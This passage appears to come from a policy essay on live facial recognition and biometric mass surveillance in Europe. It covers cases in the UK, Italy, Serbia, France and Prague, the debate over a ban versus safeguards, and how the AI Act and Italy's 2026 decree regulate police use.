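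Experiments are better at establishing causes. In an experiment with a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues report causal evidence that "dataveillance", the automated monitoring of people's data online, made people censor themselves. Follow-up focus groups supported the result. Women, older people and the less educated felt less comfortable overall, but the researchers found no evidence that the chilling effect differed between social groups. This gives some reason to doubt that only activists or minorities react to surveillance, though again the setting was online rather than in the street.

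### Whether limits on the cameras answer the fear

British police forces reply that live facial recognition only checks faces against a limited watchlist, and that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone who is not on it. According to Zalnieriute, South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified nine people for arrest. If the police are right, the system kept no biometric data on almost everyone in those crowds, and a peaceful demonstrator who is not on the watchlist has little to fear from live facial recognition except a false alert.

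The reply depends on who decides which people go on the watchlist. Ed Bridges, a campaigner, took South Wales Police to court over its use of the cameras, including at a protest against an arms fair in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the technology unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place the cameras. The court did not find the scanning disproportionate, so clearer rules could in principle meet its main objection.

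Deleting live data also doesn't remove ordinary recordings. The Russian government told the Strasbourg court that Glukhin was not on any wanted list, but the police found him by starting from pictures someone else had posted online. A demonstrator in London who believes the police's promise about live cameras may still worry that an officer will later search footage of the march.

Even a complete and truthful promise works only if people know about it and believe it. Computer Weekly reports that the UN study found surveillance can change behaviour whether it is real, suggested or merely perceived. People cannot tell by looking at a camera whether it is connected to facial recognition, which watchlist it uses or when the data is deleted. Published watchlist rules, independent audits and a duty to record every search would give people better reasons to trust the police. Russia had no duty to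 record searches.

A ban would face a similar problem, because the cameras would remain and a frightened protester would have to believe that the police had switched the software off. But a ban would be easier to understand than rules about thresholds, watchlists and deletion, and any discovered use of the software would show that the police had broken it.

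## European deployments, function creep and the case for a ban

Choosing strict rules over a ban means trusting police forces and city councils to follow them. Belu's worry that surveillance will outlast its original purpose is a reason to doubt they will. Campaigners call the spread of a system to new purposes function creep, and several European deployments have now run long enough to show whether it happens.

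### Como and Belgrade

In September 2018 Huawei showed its surveillance products to Como, a small Italian city near the Swiss border. Como then bought a system of six cameras for a park beside its railway station. The software could recognise faces, look for people on a blacklist and send an alert when someone loitered or left a package behind. The head of the city's police wrote that a sense of insecurity had spread because hundreds of migrants were stuck in the park in 2016 after failing to cross into Switzerland. The local chief of the state police, however, said the area had no specific crime problem. Both statements appear in Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy*, which Riccardo Coluccini, an official representative of the campaign's citizens' initiative, wrote with two others.

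Como assessed the risks to people's rights only after it had awarded the contract, and it did not consider the software's accuracy. On 26 February 2020 Italy's data protection authority ordered the city to suspend facial recognition, because no national law authorised it. Three months later the city installed more facial recognition cameras in other areas, saying they were switched off and meant for future use. By August, local newspapers were reporting that the cameras had failed the city's own tests.

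In early 2019 Serbia's interior ministry announced that the police would install about 1,000 Huawei cameras with facial recognition at 800 places in Belgrade, to make the streets safer and help find wanted people. The ministry refused to release the procurement documents to SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights organisation, which found details of the project on Huawei's website instead. SHARE and two other groups then criticised the ministry's impact assessment, and in November 2019 Serbia's data protection commissioner agreed that the assessment did not meet the legal requirements.

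The ministry responded with a draft police law that would have legalised biometric surveillance. It withdrew the draft in September 2021 after public criticism, and did the same with a second version in December 2022. This left Belgrade with the cameras but no law authorising live recognition. The ministry has denied using live recognition, but outsiders can't easily check that claim. Serbia is not an EU member, so the AI Act does not bind its police.

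### French schools and the Paris Olympics

In 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice, to keep intruders out and shorten queues. An administrative court in Marseille struck down the plan in February 2020, ending the trial before it could spread to other schools. The judges held that pupils could not freely consent to a system run by people with authority over them, and that the region had not shown that ordinary badges would be inadequate.

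The French government took a different approach for the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed the police and transport operators to use software that analyses camera images at large events and alerts staff to eight kinds of incident, such as a dangerously dense crowd, an abandoned bag or a person on the ground. The law forbids facial recognition and any processing of biometric data. Reclaim Your Face nevertheless said it legalised biometric surveillance, arguing that software that analyses how people move has to process data about their bodies. The government replies that the software detects incidents and does not identify anyone.

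Parliament set the experiment to end in March 2025, more than six months after the Games. An official evaluation found that the software worked fairly well at detecting people in closed areas and badly at finding abandoned objects. Parliament still voted to extend the experiment to 2027 in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 on the procedural ground that it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then included another extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

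### Prague airport

Czech police used live facial recognition at Václav Havel Airport to look for wanted and missing people. The system started in 2018, according to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, though Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* gives 2019. In 2021 the Czech EDRi member Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe) objected that no law specifically permitted the system, and later complained to the data protection authority. The authority's inspection took almost four years and confirmed that the police had broken data protection law.

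From February 2025 the AI Act also required court approval. The police did not have it but kept the system running until August. Danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* reports that the High Court in Prague authorised the system's return for up to 12 months at the end of 2025, apparently the first application of the AI Act's rules on live identification. The system must stay disconnected from the internet, and trained staff must check each match. It stores data for 90 days. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that the police were preparing to restart it in February 2026. If the 12 months ran from the ruling, the permit is about to expire.

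### Which uses widened

The Czech government approved extending the airport system from the transit areas to the whole airport and increasing the number of cameras from 100 to 145, according to Biometric Update's *Expanded use of facial recognition at Prague international airport approved*. The police were still looking for the same kinds of people, though, so the system's purpose did not change.

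A better example of function creep is a second Czech system, which began operating in August 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Czech data protection authorities question police use of facial recognition*. The police use it to compare pictures of unidentified people with about 20 million photographs from identity cards and passports. People supplied those photographs to get a document, and the police now search them. According to EDRi, the police cite identifying the dead as one use. EDRi warns that they could also use the system to identify demonstrators, but gives no case in which they have.

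IuRe's Jan Vobořil predicts that the authorities will extend the airport rules to other public spaces. This hasn't happened, but the fear is reasonable. Patrik Nacher, a deputy speaker of the Czech parliament, has raised the possibility of facial recognition at every first-league football stadium, according to ČT24's *Nacher a Havránek probrali rozpoznávání obličejů na stadionech*.

Hungary went further than France, Como or Belgrade by allowing police to use facial recognition for petty offences. French politicians tried to extend an Olympic surveillance measure beyond the Games, but did not add facial recognition to it. Como prepared to expand its system by installing the extra cameras, but the regulator's order prevented the expansion. In Belgrade, the spread of live recognition remains a fear, because nobody has shown that the police switched it on.

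These cases can't show how often function creep happens. Campaigners took them up because something had gone wrong, and nobody has counted the systems that kept to their original purpose. But they do show that a regulator's victory can be temporary. In Como, Belgrade and Prague, authorities or campaigners objected that the legal basis was missing or inadequate, and a government can answer that objection by passing a law.

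### A ban or strict safeguards

The campaign's main objection is that searching a crowd means scanning everyone's face. In its 2020 position paper, EDRi compares this to putting the public in "a perpetual, omnipotent line-up". However, it accepts targeted identification checks if they are proportionate and people can challenge abuse.

The campaign's other reasons concern the institutions that run the cameras. A campaign essay on the discussion site about:intel expands on the complaint about a legal grey area, saying that EU law lets the police process biometric data under three broad conditions. Regulators and campaigners are therefore on an "endless treadmill", stopping one system while others appear. Installed cameras also make a new use cheap, since the operator may need only new software. The body that wants the system usually judges for itself whether it is necessary, as Como did after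 signing the contract.

The essay compares biometric mass surveillance to asbestos and to thalidomide for morning sickness, which the EU forbids because no safeguard could make them acceptable. These examples show that lawmakers sometimes prohibit a use outright. But the comparison assumes that the harm from surveillance is as settled as the injuries thalidomide caused to babies, when people still dispute how much a camera harms a passer-by whose data the system deletes within a second.

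Supporters of the cameras begin with people the police urgently need to find. An officer can't memorise thousands of faces, and an abducted child may be in a station for only a few minutes. Prague's system helped the police detain 155 wanted people, including serious offenders, according to Expats.cz's *Czech news in brief for August 1* (2025). It can also help them recognise a suspect travelling on altered documents, a purpose Pitterlingová describes in *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport*. London's Metropolitan Police credited live cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

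On this view, a judge can limit a search to serious cases, a particular place and a short period, and the police can delete the data of everyone who does not match. A passer-by would then lose less privacy than in a bag search. An absolute ban would stop the police from using the software even when they had good evidence that a kidnapper was in a particular building. Supporters of a ban have to accept that some victims might not be found, and the campaign seldom says so plainly in its texts.

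The arrest figures do not show how many of these people the police would have caught without live recognition. The 155 detentions at Prague's airport since 2019 amount to about two a month, and the airport handled more than 16 million passengers in 2024. How much those detentions matter depends on who was detained. Still, the figures rule out the claim that live recognition never helps the police.

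Strict safeguards would answer some of the campaign's reasons for a ban much better than others. A clear statute would remove the legal grey area, though possibly by permitting what the campaign wants to stop. Requiring an independent judge's approval would largely solve the problem of police forces deciding for themselves whether surveillance is necessary. But the judge would still hear mainly from the police, because passers-by would not know about the application and would have nobody to represent them.

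No safeguard can resolve the objection that scanning a crowd processes everyone's data, because even the quickest deletion happens after the analysis. Whether this objection justifies a ban still depends on how much one values anonymity in public.

The risk of new uses also remains, at least in part. Parliament can change the rules that a judge enforces on the police, as Hungary's did, and it could also repeal a ban. A ban would still be a better barrier if it kept cities from buying the software, because a later government would then have to pay for a system and defend it in public. If it only forbade cities to switch the software on, they could keep the cameras and wait for the law to change, as Como intended. A ban would also have to be enforced. According to EDRi, the Prague police broke the AI Act for about six months.

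### Belu's three objections and the final AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Belu objected in her article that its ban on live identification applied only to law enforcement, had exceptions that were too broad, and didn't cover identification after the event. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a text that would have met most of her objections. It banned live identification in public spaces for everyone, without exceptions, and allowed identification after the event only for police who were investigating a serious crime and had a court's permission. National governments wanted the police to have more freedom to use the technology, and negotiators restored exceptions for live use that December. The resulting prohibitions, in Article 5, have applied since February 2025.

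Belu's complaint about who the law binds still holds. Article 5 restricts live identification only for law enforcement. That includes a company acting on behalf of the police, but not a shop or another public authority acting for its own purposes. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, those uses are left to other law, chiefly the EU's data protection regulation. It generally forbids companies from identifying people by their biometric data, but it has exceptions, such as explicit consent, and regulators have to enforce it.

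*Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá* (Trojánek, 2026) reports that Czech businesses have begun to use such systems. The tobacconist chain Traficon has scanned customers' faces since the summer of 2026 to target advertising, and the music festival Beats for Love has used facial recognition against ticket fraud. Trojánek's organisation, IuRe, thinks both may be illegal. Traficon's use is similar to Belu's example of advertising pizza to men and salad to women. Article 5 prohibits software that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, but it does not forbid guessing a customer's gender.

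Belu got part of what she wanted on the exceptions. The police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The Commission's draft covered 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final list has 16, with a maximum sentence of at least four years, but it still includes drug trafficking and organised robbery as well as terrorism and murder.

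The police also need prior authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority, except in an emergency, when they must apply within 24 hours. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and they may use live identification only if national law allows it. The Prague court approved a whole system for up to a year, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires permission for "each use" and limits the search to specific people. If other courts do the same, the exceptions will be much broader in practice than they appear in the Act.

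Her third complaint, about retrospective use, remains largely valid. Article 5 does not forbid it. When police search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to obtain authorisation no later than 48 hours after starting. They don't need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, which is often the search that matters. The Act prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, but it does not require the crime to be serious.

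The guidelines do close one loophole that might have let police delay a live search by a few minutes and call it retrospective. The Commission says a delay counts as significant only if the person is likely to have left the place by then, so a search of a crowd still in the square would be live.

Belu also feared that the draft would make databases such as Clearview AI's "completely ok" for the police. Clearview, an American company, built its database from photographs on the internet. She overstated the danger, because a practice that one law does not prohibit may still break another. Sweden's data protection authority had already fined the Swedish police in February 2021 for using Clearview. The final Act also prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

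### National laws in late 2026

Italy has changed its position the most. In April 2021, a year after the Como decision, its data protection authority found that a live facial recognition system planned by the interior ministry would be unlawful because it had no legal basis, according to Statewatch's *Italy*. Filippo Sensi, a member of parliament, proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Italy DPA blocks facial recognition system, MP proposes moratorium*. Parliament adopted one that December, with an exception for the police, and later extended it to the end of 2025.

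In 2026 the Italian government drafted a decree to let the police use live identification. A critical submission to the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house, called biometric identification the decree's most problematic part. On 30 July a Commission spokesman told reporters that facial recognition in public spaces was "a prohibited practice", but he declined to judge the Italian draft, according to Sarda News' *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles* (2026). He did not mention the AI Act's exceptions, which Magenta (2026) listed the next day in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*. The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August.

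The decree took effect on 30 September. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, the police may now use live identification to find fugitives and people suspected of certain crimes, if a judicial authority approves. At events with particular security needs, they may store images of people's faces for seven days and link them to the names on their tickets, but they may run facial recognition only after a crime. Marches can count as such events, according to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026). Marchers have no tickets, but they will know that the police can keep their pictures for a week and search them if someone commits a crime.

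Vinciguerra also reports that the police may use retrospective recognition only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, not to search large archives for a suspect. On this point Italy is stricter than the AI Act. Supporters of regulation can fairly cite this limit as evidence that political pressure produces better safeguards. The campaign can reply that the decree legalised live recognition by police in Italy.

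Belu warned that the AI Act might legalise biometric mass surveillance. Under the Act, police can use live recognition only if their country passes its own law allowing it. But the Act gives governments a list of permitted purposes to copy, and both Italy's decree and the Prague permit rely on it. Without the Act, those governments might have legalised the cameras anyway, perhaps with fewer limits.

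The EU's rules on retrospective searches were due to apply from August 2026, with the rest of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those requirements until December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It did not propose loosening Article 5's limits on live identification. During such a delay, police searching recordings would have to follow data protection law and national rules, but not yet the AI Act's requirement to obtain authorisation. In July 2026, *AI Act all'italiana* (Padella, 2026) described the European guarantees as already weakened by the Omnibus.
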